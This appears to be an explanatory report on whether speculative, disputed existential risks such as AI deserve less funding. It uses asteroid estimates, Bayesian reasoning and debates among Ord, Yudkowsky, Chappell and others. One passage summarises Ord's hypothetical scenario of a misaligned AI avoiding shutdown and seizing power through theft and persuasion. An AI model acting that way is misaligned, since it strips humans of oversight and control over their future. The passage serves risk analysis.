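# Whether speculative risks should get fewer resources, and how to weigh existential risks that experts dispute

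## What makes a risk speculative, and what allocation depends on

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) appear on lists of such risks. Governments and foundations have limited money for reducing these risks, and they have the most trouble deciding how much to spend on *speculative* ones, which are estimated mainly from argument and judgement rather than from observed frequencies or a tested model. Many of these are also *low-consensus* risks, meaning that informed people differ widely on their size, often by factors of ten or more. The question is whether this disagreement is itself a reason to spend less on them.

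Asteroid impact is among the least speculative existential risks, and loss of control over AI is among the most. Astronomers estimate the chance of an impact from observed small impacts, counts of asteroids and the physics of orbits, while estimates for AI come from argument. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) emphasize this difference in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Asteroids are a purely physical system, and they think the methods that work there do not carry over to other existential risks.

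### How astronomers estimate the asteroid risk

The estimate starts with a count of near-Earth asteroids, and astronomers had identified more than 40,000 by November 2025, according to the European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* (2025). They have found most of those wider than a kilometre. In August 2025, NASA (2025) reported 11,373 known asteroids wider than 140 metres and estimated that 14,000 more were still to be found.

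In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that any one of these asteroids hits the Earth. They simulated five million asteroids with realistic orbits for 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Over 750 million asteroid-years, that is a chance of $4 \times 10^{-9}$ per asteroid per year. Multiplying this by the 22,800 asteroids over 140 metres that probably exist gives $9.1 \times 10^{-5}$ impacts a year, or one in about 11,000 years. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three hits. Two hits would have given $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ a year, and four would have given $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$.

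Small impacts give an independent check on models of how often asteroids hit Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor say thousands have been observed. The public list of fireballs detected by US government sensors since 1988 has only nearly 1,000 entries, according to *Perspectives and challenges in bolide infrasound processing and interpretation* (2024), but astronomers can also use flashes on the Moon and Apollo seismometer records, as *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) does. The match between fireballs and models is decent but imperfect. Fireballs suggest that a 10-metre object hits about every ten years, while *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a population model built on telescope surveys, gives 17 years, and its successor *NEOMOD 3* (2024) gives about 40. The models also cover objects larger than any that people have seen strike. *NEOMOD 3* estimates that an object wider than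 a kilometre hits once every 570,000 to 660,000 years.

How many people a large impact would kill is much less certain than how often one happens. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how data from nuclear tests, plus some physics, give a threshold at which dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nugent and colleagues are more cautious, noting that researchers have little data on global effects, so they can hardly validate their models of them, and that every study of high-energy impacts stresses the uncertainty. So even for the standard example of a well-understood existential risk, estimates of frequency are well tested but estimates of deaths rely on proxies.

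For AI there is no comparable count. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) presents the case as a series of steps. Researchers may build AI that surpasses humans in almost every domain. They do not yet know how to give such a system human values, whether by writing them down or having it learn them. A capable system with a flawed goal has reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, since both help with nearly any goal. It could gain power through the internet, stolen money, and people it persuades or pays. If it succeeded, humanity might lose control of its future for good. Ord supports these steps with surveys of researchers and with analogies to what humans did to chimpanzees' prospects and how dictators used words to take over countries, but none of this evidence gives a frequency.

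### Four things "speculative" can mean

People call a risk speculative for at least four reasons, and the reasons come apart.

One reason to call a risk speculative is that nobody has observed the event. Nobody has observed a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth, but astronomers estimate how often this happens using a model they have checked against smaller impacts.

A risk can also be speculative because it lacks a tested model. Nuclear weapons have exploded in war and in tests, for example, but no one has a tested account of how a nuclear war would end humanity. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that no known scientific pathway leads from all-out war with current arsenals to extinction. He also expected the arsenals to grow.

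A risk may also depend on a long chain of inferences, as climate change does. Ord breaks it into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will produce, and how much damage the warming will do. But researchers can test the links separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change long gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and later narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, adds that climate researchers work with precise concepts such as temperature and sea level, while the arguments about AI use ambiguous ones such as "objectives" and "intelligence".

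When nobody can test the links, small differences of judgement compound. Suppose an argument has five steps, and that each probability assumes the earlier steps hold. Someone who gives every step 90% arrives at 59%. Someone who gives every step 60% arrives at 8%. The two agree that each step is more likely than not, and they still differ by a factor of seven. (A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Ord thinks AI would deserve close attention even if his argument were wrong in its particulars, because other dangers could come with it.)

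The last reason is disagreement among experts, but they can disagree about asteroids too. Studies of the near-Earth population implied about seven impacts per billion years by objects wider than 10 kilometres, roughly the size that probably killed the dinosaurs. Models of how asteroids drift in from the main belt implied between 0.5 and 1. Nesvorný and Roig (2017), in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids*, found that the gap arose mainly because researchers had applied the impact probability of small asteroids to large ones, which travel on different orbits. Experts' estimates for a physical system had differed by a factor of seven or more, and researchers were able to find out why.

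A claim can also be speculative without being much disputed among experts. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how readers would react if the two of them put an 80% probability on aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would take the estimate seriously. No observations or model support it, and hardly any experts disagree with one another about it.

Loss of control over AI is speculative in all four ways, and the debate about it gets muddled partly because people object to different ones. Someone who objects to untested models doesn't object to a long chain of tested links, while someone who wants to defer to experts cares about their disagreement and may not mind the lack of observations.

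### A low probability and a poorly supported one

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim, given what they know. Take a coin that you know to be fair, and your credence in heads is 50%. Take a coin of unknown bias, with no reason to favour either side, and your credence is again 50%. The difference shows when you toss them. If you began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, then after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses of the unknown coin your credence in another head should be

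$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

One head raises your credence in heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 2/3, and ten heads in a row raise it to 11/12, while for the fair coin it stays at 1/2. Philosophers use the term *resilience* for how little a credence would be expected to change with more evidence.

Resilience makes no difference to the expected winnings from a single bet that you must accept or decline now. It matters if you can toss the coin a few times before betting, because those tosses are useful only for the unknown coin. It also matters to people who dislike unknown odds.

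A low probability can be resilient. In 1958, the astronomer Ernst Öpik put the yearly chance of an impact by an asteroid wider than 130 metres at $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. After sixty years of new discoveries, a 2021 estimate for asteroids over 140 metres was $4 \times 10^{-5}$. The record compiled by Nugent and colleagues also includes a 1997 estimate that was ten times higher, but they conclude that the asteroids still undiscovered probably resemble the known ones. Other low probabilities are poorly supported. For example, Garfinkel thinks it reasonable to start below 1% for the chance of extinction through the collapse of honeybees, based on very little information.

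When evidence is thin, estimates of a risk depend heavily on a person's *prior*, the credence they hold before considering a specific argument or piece of evidence. Suppose an argument is four times as likely to look convincing if the danger is real as if it is not. It should move a person with a 50% prior to 80%, and a person with a 1% prior only to about 4%. Garfinkel suspects that differences in priors explain much of the spread in estimates about AI. Some people seem to start not far from 50% and wait for evidence to lower their estimate, while he and others start low and need arguments to raise theirs.

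One way to set a prior is to find a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and use how often the event happened among them. An insurer, for example, uses accidents among similar drivers. For natural risks, Ord uses humanity's own past. He pointed out on the podcast Clearer Thinking that humans have survived some 2,000 centuries of asteroids and eruptions. If the natural risk were 1 in 100 per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion; at 1 in 1,000 it would be about 14%; at Ord's best guess of 1 in 10,000 it would be 82%. Only survivors can make this calculation, which could bias it, but Ord adds that other species typically last about 10,000 centuries. A new technology has no comparable track record. People have tried reference classes for AI such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider all the ones they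 list uninformative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

### What an allocation depends on

An option's *expected value* is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and a one-in-ten chance has an expected loss of 800 million. The second risk, whose probability is less certain, looks 100,000 times as important, but that does not mean it should get 100,000 times as much money, or even more money than the first.

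What matters for a budget is how much good the next unit of money does:

$$\text{value of the next unit} = V \times p \times f$$

Here $V$ is what is at stake, $p$ is the probability of the catastrophe if nobody spends more, and $f$ is the fraction of that risk that the next unit of spending removes. Suppose a 1-in-10 risk is so poorly understood that the next $100 million would remove only a hundred-thousandth of it. That would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. If the same sum would remove a hundredth of a 1-in-1,000 risk, it would lower the probability by one in 100,000, which is ten times as much even though the risk is a hundred times smaller.

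What others already spend affects $f$, because the most useful projects usually get money first. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, pulled out of the field. The next grant there could therefore do more good than before, even if nuclear risk hasn't changed. Another grant to look for asteroids wider than a kilometre would do less good than earlier ones, since surveys have already found most of them, according to ESA's *Discovery Statistics* (2025).

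So a risk can be speculative in both $p$ and $f$. People who cannot say how a catastrophe would happen will often struggle to say what would prevent it. The baseline can also be hard to define, as a reader pointed out in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact assuming nobody tries to deflect the object. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make their systems controllable so that they will sell, so it's unclear what "no further effort" would look like.

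### Ord's estimates of 2020

The best-known attempt to assign probabilities to the whole list of risks is a table in *The Precipice*, which gives Toby Ord's personal estimates for the following hundred years.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
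| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

Ord ranked AI as the highest risk, though in the same book he called it "the most speculative case for a major risk". He argued that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a robust case for a tiny one, such as the risk from asteroids. Garfinkel's explanation for the ranking depends on how hard each risk is to analyse.

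Ord presented the figures as orders of magnitude and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird (2020) found even that range surprisingly confident for such a topic. Aird also noted that the table covers the scale of each risk, but not how much anyone can do about it or how many people are already trying. The table therefore gives $p$ in the formula above, but not $f$.

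The AI estimate is hard to revise in either direction. By 2024 Ord thought that the main scenario in his book, an agent trained to maximise reward, did not directly apply to language models, though he expected people to build agents out of them. He still said that none of his four main estimates, for climate, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, had changed much. That may just be because he rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten. It may also be that the AI estimate never depended closely on the details of the argument, which is roughly what critics of such estimates suspect.

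An appeal to caution doesn't settle what to do with a number like this either. Ord retells a story in which the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi discussed whether an atomic bomb was possible. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the bomb would work and preparing for it.

People today give five main answers to the question of how to weigh speculative risks. Some say to judge a risk by the arguments about it, largely regardless of who accepts them. Others would give real weight to what experts believe, since most people cannot check the arguments for themselves. A more sceptical group would discount any untested estimate, and more heavily the shakier it is. Garfinkel and others think it can make sense to spend more on poorly understood risks, because their danger is harder to rule out. Narayanan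 and Kapoor would keep disputed probabilities out of public policy, because a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a justification they could reasonably accept.

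## The case for judging a risk by the arguments, not by who accepts them

The first of the five answers is that a funder should consider only how likely the catastrophe is and how much more spending would reduce the risk. People who hold this view accept that speculativeness matters. It can lower the probability $p$, because an untested argument is more likely to be wrong. It can also lower $f$, the fraction of the risk that the next unit of spending removes, because people who don't know how a disaster would unfold may work on the wrong problem or have few good projects to fund. But a careful estimate of $p$ and $f$ already includes these doubts, so a funder who discounts the risk further "because it's speculative" counts them twice.

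Suppose an argument, if sound, would imply a 20% chance of catastrophe. A funder thinks the argument has a 1-in-10 chance of being sound and that the danger is negligible otherwise, so she puts $p$ at 2%. She also thinks there is a 1-in-5 chance that the available projects aim at the right problem, in which case $100 million would remove a thousandth of the risk. That makes $f$ 1 in 5,000. Spending the money would lower the chance of catastrophe by

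$$0.02 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 4 \times 10^{-6},$$

or four in a million. Compare a well-measured risk of 1 in 1,000, of which the same sum would remove a five-hundredth. There the money buys two in a million, so the speculative risk wins by two to one. If the funder now divides her figure by ten because the risk is speculative, it loses by five to one. But she already divided by ten when she gave the argument a 1-in-10 chance of being sound. If she thinks another factor of ten is due, then she really gives the argument a 1-in-100 chance, and she should say so and defend it.

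Some people do want the extra deduction. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges readers to dismiss long-range forecasts that come with low confidence. But low confidence in a forecast means that it could move a long way up or down. Dismissing it amounts to setting $p$ at zero, which is a very confident estimate.

The double-counting argument works only if the first estimate already includes the doubt. A funder who copied the 20% straight from the argument for the risk has not counted the doubt, so a deduction would correct her mistake. People who discount untested estimates often suspect that most funders have done this. Someone who dislikes unknown odds as such has a separate reason for a deduction that doesn't depend on the size of $p$. The double-counting argument therefore leaves open how much doubt a speculative risk deserves. It only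 requires people to include the doubt in $p$ and $f$, where others can see and dispute it.

### Complaints about the believers

An *object-level* reason is about the risk itself, such as how the disaster would happen, how likely it is, or what would reduce it. A *meta-level* reason is about the people who believe in the risk, or about their methods. In one online discussion, a commenter who takes AI risk seriously complained that critics mostly offer meta-level reasons. They call the believers biased and too much alike, accuse them of trusting a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction over real experts, and point out that the cause suits the interests of people with mathematics degrees. The commenter granted that he might be biased, but he didn't see why he should therefore drop his views about how neural networks behave. He asked critics to argue that the chance of AI killing everyone this century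 is below about 2%, or that it is 10% and nobody can do anything about it, which in this report's terms are arguments about $p$ and $f$.

Another commenter replied that this asks critics to accept a method many of them reject, splitting the future into separate risks and giving each a probability. A third suggested that people who studied both society's vulnerabilities and hazards such as AI might find a vulnerability that is more urgent to work on than AI. The first commenter was happy with that, as long as those people named the vulnerability.

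The charge of bias matters more in some cases than he allows. If a funder accepts the 1 in 10 estimate in Ord's table because she thinks Ord is careful, anything that skews his judgement also skews her estimate, whereas his biases no longer matter to it once she has checked each step of the argument herself. Most people do some of both, so a charge of bias bears on their estimates to the extent that they rely on someone else's judgement.

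### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page in their online supplement, mostly recommends reading both sides and judging who argues better. Yudkowsky and Soares think explanations of why experts disagree should come as an afterthought.

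Three scientists shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn loudly about superintelligence, and the third, Yann LeCun, dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works, so AI must be an immature field. A field's immaturity is usually reassuring, but not in this case, because AI companies *grow* their systems by training them and can make them more capable every year without knowing how they work inside. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without understanding it in detail, so physicists were nowhere near building one when they were still arguing about the basic properties of matter. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation in AI to physicists still bickering about the basics while setting off larger and larger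 explosions.

The analogy weakens the claim that a field this confused can't produce anything dangerous. It gives less support to the claim that the danger is large, because people in an immature field can overestimate a hazard as easily as they underestimate it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis.

Their diagnosis is also open to question. Hinton and LeCun may agree about how a neural network is trained and still disagree about what a far more capable one would do in the world. Experts in mature fields also disagree about the effects of technologies they understand. Physicists understand nuclear weapons in detail, for example, but Ord's remarks on nuclear war suggest that this knowledge isn't enough to determine whether such a war could end humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed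 that a global thermonuclear war risked global catastrophe, but this is a guess, and it concerns a weaker claim than extinction.

### Chappell's minimal argument

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks a person needs to accept very little about AI before it makes sense to do something about its risks.

1. Superintelligence is a matter of time. Nothing in principle rules it out, and nobody should assume that society will prevent it.
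2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away. Reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five.
3. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. Even if progress is slow, people could gradually lose control.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions even if there is only a 1% chance that a technology humanity might not survive will arrive within a decade.

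That 1% is the chance that the technology is built, so the chance of catastrophe is lower. If superintelligence had a 1-in-10 chance of ending humanity, a 1% chance of building it would mean a 0.1% risk, or an expected loss of 8 million of the people now alive, which is still a lot. But Chappell's conclusion is also modest, because he leaves open what the response should be. He is arguing against people who think the subject isn't worth discussing at all.

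The fullest published objection came from an AI researcher who replied to him online and rejected the second premise. The researcher argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance of it arriving in a particular decade starts far below 1%, and raising that estimate would take evidence. The researcher saw hardly any such evidence, arguing that language models cannot work out what they are bad at and then learn it efficiently, so progress with them isn't progress towards superintelligence.

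Chappell answered that this decade is unusual, because AI has recently surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think more of the same could lead to superintelligence. He suggested asking whether the present would make a list, written at the end of history, of the 100 greatest breakthrough periods in computer science before superintelligence. The researcher brought up Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do. Progress must have looked very fast to her, yet it took another century to build ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer. Chappell replied that Lovelace should have given continued rapid progress a real chance, even while thinking a hurdle was about 99% likely.

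Chappell is right that when one unlikely event fails to happen, that doesn't show the estimated odds were wrong. But Lovelace's case does show how easily a period can seem special to the people living through it, and nobody knows how many such periods to expect before the one that matters. Both of them ended up asking whether current systems are a step towards superintelligence.

The researcher had a second objection, which would apply even if the chance were 1%: AI safety isn't neglected, because companies, universities and governments already work on it, and nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. That last claim seems too strong, because researchers can study today's systems for problems that might carry over. But Chappell's argument does have a gap here. He gives reasons to think that $V \times p$ is large but none to think that $f$ is, and he said he didn't know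 enough about safety research to comment.

Another commenter guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million, which implies an expected loss of 800 lives instead of 8 million. The only reason the commenter gave was that they knew of no quantitative empirical model suggesting otherwise.

### Is "lack of proof" evidence?

That commenter seems to treat the absence of a model as a reason for a very low number. People who want to judge risks by the arguments often regard this as a mistake, and one defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tried to explain why with an example. Suppose that before telescopes, somebody makes a wild claim about the planets and backs it with a convoluted argument. You started at 1%, and the argument doesn't impress you, so you stay near 1%. In a list of arguments for and against the claim, you could leave this one out of the "for"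 column. But you shouldn't add "lack of proof" to the "against" column, because it describes your list rather than the planets. You disbelieve the claim because your prior was low.

This is correct if nobody has looked for proof. Once people have looked, it depends on what they should have expected to find. Let $d$ be the chance that a search turns up convincing evidence if the risk is real, and $e$ the chance that it does so if the risk isn't real. If the search finds nothing, then

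$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-d}{1-e}.$$

Someone who gives a risk a 20% probability puts the odds at 1 to 4. If a search for a good argument had a 90% chance of succeeding were the risk real, and a 10% chance otherwise, then finding nothing cuts the odds to 1 to 36, or just under 3%. If those chances were 10% and 5%, finding nothing would only lower the probability from 20% to 19%. The probability stays the same only when the two chances are equal. So anyone who would worry more after finding a good argument has to worry at least slightly less after looking for one and failing.

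Asteroid surveys are the clearest case of a search with a high $d$. A telescope survey would very probably have spotted most kilometre-wide objects, so an empty patch of sky is good evidence that nothing that size is there. For a danger from a machine nobody has built, $d$ depends on the argument. The book's defender gave the example of an argument for doom that predicted all of today's large language models would be obviously sociopathic. Well-behaved models would count against that argument. If an argument only makes predictions about much more capable systems, the behaviour of today's models is not evidence for or against it.

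The sceptic in the exchange replied, reasonably, that an author who writes a whole book will presumably include the best arguments, so a reader who finds none of them convincing has learned something. Suppose a book has a 60% chance of being convincing if its thesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Then a reader who gave the thesis a 20% probability should lower it to 12.5% after finding the book unconvincing. The defender agreed that weak evidence counts against a claim if we would expect strong evidence were the claim true, but he described the book as a short introduction for the general public, which shouldn't leave any reader very confident. That would make 60% too high and the drop smaller. Either way, the funder should include the drop in $p$ and not discount for it again.

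### Yudkowsky against modesty

All this asks a good deal of readers, who might sensibly prefer to ask what most experts think. Yudkowsky has argued against making a habit of that since 2006. He calls the habit *modesty*, and LessWrong's *Modest Epistemology*, a reference entry on a discussion site where he has long written, distinguishes it from humility. A humble person expects to make mistakes. A modest person trusts average opinion over their own even when they have strong arguments for their own view. (It has serious defenders: Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of any one peer.)

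Yudkowsky thinks you should first ask how well the institution you disagree with is set up to get the answer right. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he says he would never bet against the relative prices of large company shares over the next few months, because thousands of clever people study those prices and quickly learn whether they were right. Anyone who spots an error can make a fortune by trading on it, which corrects the price. He did disagree with the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. Its governors would earn no bonus for fixing this, and outsiders could neither fix it nor profit from knowing about it. So the mistake could persist, and someone who read good economics blogs could reasonably believe they had spotted it.

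Yudkowsky reported that the bank then changed course in 2013 and that real growth jumped to 2.3% after a falling trend. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found no falling trend apart from the Great Recession. The economy grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett saw no clear change of trend after the new governor took over. Inflation also didn't stay near the bank's 2% target, at least until 2022. A commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that the bank never created enough money to raise inflation, so nobody has tried the policy he favoured. Barnett had some sympathy with this argument but considered it unproven. Even if the commenter is right, the example gives no evidence that Yudkowsky knew better than the bank. Barnett describes it as one of only two major anecdotes that the book offers for that kind of claim.

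The point about incentives doesn't depend on Japan, and it fits existential risks well. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and an expert who underrates such a risk may never learn of the mistake. So expert opinion on these risks lacks the incentives that make share prices trustworthy. But that applies as much to experts who raise the alarm as to those who dismiss it, and it doesn't show that an outsider would do better. Yudkowsky himself judged the Japanese case partly by who made the arguments. He followed the economic logic as best he could, but he also trusted bloggers whose earlier predictions he had seen come true.

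Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky tries to reduce modesty to absurdity. He argues that if everyone should average their beliefs with everyone else's, atheists should move most of the way to believing in God. When he put this to a friend who favoured modesty, the friend answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky argues that the friend was then using his own judgement about when to defer, which modesty was supposed to rule out. He also supposes that about a third of the moments when people believe they are awake are dreams. Someone who could use only that statistic, and not their present experience, would have to say there is a 33% chance that they are asleep right now.

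Readers objected that hardly anyone is modest about every question. People defer on particular questions where they have reason to distrust themselves, and they defer to specialists rather than to the public. That seems fair, and Yudkowsky defers too. His colleague Anna Salamon heard out his reasons for a teaching project, still advised against it, and turned out to be right, which made him reluctant to disagree with her. He advises spending most of your time on the question itself and some of it on how reliable you and others are.

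### When false arguments are just as convincing

The strongest objection to this approach is that most people cannot tell good arguments from bad ones outside their own field. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander (2019) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, when he was young. The book seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. He stopped believing Velikovsky only after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. Noah's flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit, for example. Since some of these theories had to be false and all of them had seemed practically proven, he decided that he couldn't judge arguments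 about ancient history, and he now accepts what the professors say.

In Bayesian terms, an argument should change your beliefs only if it is more likely to look convincing when its conclusion is true than when it is false. Alexander concludes that if false arguments look convincing as often as true ones, you should ignore the argument and keep your prior. He thinks most people are right to do this most of the time, since otherwise any smooth talker could convince them of anything.

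People who favour judging the arguments can reply that Alexander had a settled body of professional opinion to fall back on, whereas the most eminent AI scientists disagree, with Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that there is nothing left to do but evaluate the arguments. Keeping your prior doesn't always mean doing nothing, either. Someone who starts at 1% and stays there already accepts Chappell's number, though someone who starts at one in ten million does not. Alexander is also glad that some people never learn to give up on arguments, because only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

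He also limits the advice to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he did not want to spend thirty years learning about the ancient Near East. A foundation with $100 million to spend can pay people to study a field for years. So the objection applies much more to an individual reader with little time than to the institutions that set most of the budget.

The people who spend years studying a risk are not a random sample, though. *But have they engaged with the arguments*, an essay discussed on LessWrong, shows how this can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people meet an argument with five steps, and at each step a fifth of those remaining find a flaw and leave. About 328 reach the end and accept it, so everyone who has "engaged with the arguments" agrees, even though about two-thirds of the people who started had an objection. Those who left had little reason to write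 their objections down. One commenter added that an abrasive leader can have the same effect, because fewer people will read far enough to refute him.

This gives another explanation for Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that many of their opponents dismiss the danger without offering much of a counterargument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, observe that criticism of the arguments for AI existential risk appears particularly in the popular media, so a reader weighing both sides may find one much less developed. *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* calls AI the most serious existential risk, but also the one where people should spend more time on doubts they can't yet put into words, because a culture that prizes explicit arguments can discourage people from taking such doubts seriously. A funder who wants to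 go by the arguments should therefore pay some of the people who walked away to write down their reasons.

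## The case for giving weight to expert opinion

The second answer treats what informed people believe about a risk as evidence about that risk. A funder who considers only the arguments and her own reaction to them ignores this evidence. People who reject an argument usually have an opinion about its conclusion, and a funder can use that opinion even if those people never write down their reasons. Lewis compares human judgement to a crummy thermometer: one reading isn't very reliable, but the average of many can be quite accurate.

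### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers usually start with a disagreement between two *epistemic peers*, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) describes two friends who have often worked out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often. This time one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the friend's figure as in their own. The first friend can't favor her answer just because she did the sum and got $43, since the other friend did the sum too.

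In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) gives a reason for giving both opinions equal weight when two equally good judges disagree. Suppose two such judges watch many close horse races, and one sides with herself every time they disagree. After enough races, she could conclude that she is the better judge because, by her own count, she won most of the disputes, even though she never checked which horses won. Elga thinks that it would be absurd to reach that conclusion this way, and that she was therefore wrong to favour herself in the first place.

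Lewis applies this to probabilities. Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver knows only their estimates and that they are equally good judges, so he says 60%. Lewis argues that over ten thousand trees, Oliver would make smaller errors this way than by leaning towards either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows, so they should say 60% too. Adam shouldn't go higher because he finds the shape of the leaves convincing, since his 80% already includes the leaves and he would be counting them twice. The benefit of averaging grows with more people. If $n$ people guess independently and equally well, the error of their average is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of one person's error, so a hundred guesses cut it to a tenth.

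Thomas Kelly (2010) argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* against the view that peers who disagree should always meet halfway. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, and one peer correctly arrives at 30% while the other arrives at 70%. If both move to 50%, then what the evidence supports makes no difference to where they end up. Kelly thinks a peer's opinion should be weighed alongside the original evidence, so the person who read that evidence correctly should move less. This seems right, but it's hard to act on because the person who misread the evidence also believes they read it correctly. Kelly also accepts that when many people independently reach the same verdict, their agreement can outweigh the original evidence.

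A funder who hasn't yet studied the risk is in Oliver's position. She hasn't formed her own view of the evidence, so Kelly's objection gives her no reason to side with one expert over another. The objection matters once she has assessed the evidence herself.

Most experts aren't exact peers. Elga notes that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so neither has to regard the other as an equally good judge of the subject. Similarly, people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI often disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether trained systems will pursue goals of their own. Each side can therefore conclude that the other has poor judgement in this area.

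Lewis asks anyone who dismisses experts by pointing out their faults, "How are you better?" Showing that economists are ideologically biased, for example, doesn't favour an amateur who has the same biases and knows less economics. According to a review in The Philosopher, Ballantyne argues that people who see bias in their opponents may just be showing a bias of their own, the tendency to discount their own biases.

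### Which people to ask

Who counts as an expert on an unprecedented risk is often unclear. Lewis gives the example of astronomers who thought space travel was infeasible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need but weren't experts on whether anyone could produce it. Similarly, most AI researchers are experts on making systems work, and far fewer study what much more capable systems would do to the world.

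In *Common sense as a prior*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls their shared standards "elite common sense", and his rough guide to who counts is the top tenth of people with an Ivy League or equivalent education. On many subjects these people would defer to specialists, so he would too. He wants to choose people by signs of good judgement that almost anyone would accept, because the people who impress you personally probably share your blind spots.

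The phrase "if they had your evidence" makes this less conservative than it sounds, because you can disagree with what the coalition currently believes as long as you think you could persuade them.

Beckstead also gives more weight to people's conclusions than to their stated reasons, since people can be right without knowing why. Villagers in Java treated night blindness by dripping the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into children's eyes. They then fed the children the rest of the liver, which they didn't consider part of the treatment but which supplied the vitamin A the children needed. The example supports Beckstead's point, but the villagers could see whether children recovered. Nobody has been able to learn by trial and error which beliefs prevent extinction, so there is less reason to trust people's opinions about it beyond the reasons they can give.

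### From dissent to doubt

Suppose a funder finds an argument for a risk convincing, then learns that most of the experts who read it don't. She might reason that if the evidence were as strong as it looks to her, it would have persuaded more of them. Lewis proposes that people who think they have spotted something the experts missed test this by publishing it and seeing how many experts change their minds. Beckstead proposes much the same test, but stresses that convincing people is different from beating them in a debate, since an ordinary high school student could lose an argument about evolution to the world's smartest creationist and should hardly change his mind as a result.

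The inference can be very strong. Suppose each expert would have a 50% chance of accepting the argument if it were sound, and a 30% chance if it were not. A funder who initially gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound asks ten experts, and three accept it. That result is 0.44 times as likely if the argument is sound as if it isn't, so she should lower her probability to about 31%. If she asks a hundred experts and thirty accept it, she should lower it to about 1 in 3,700.

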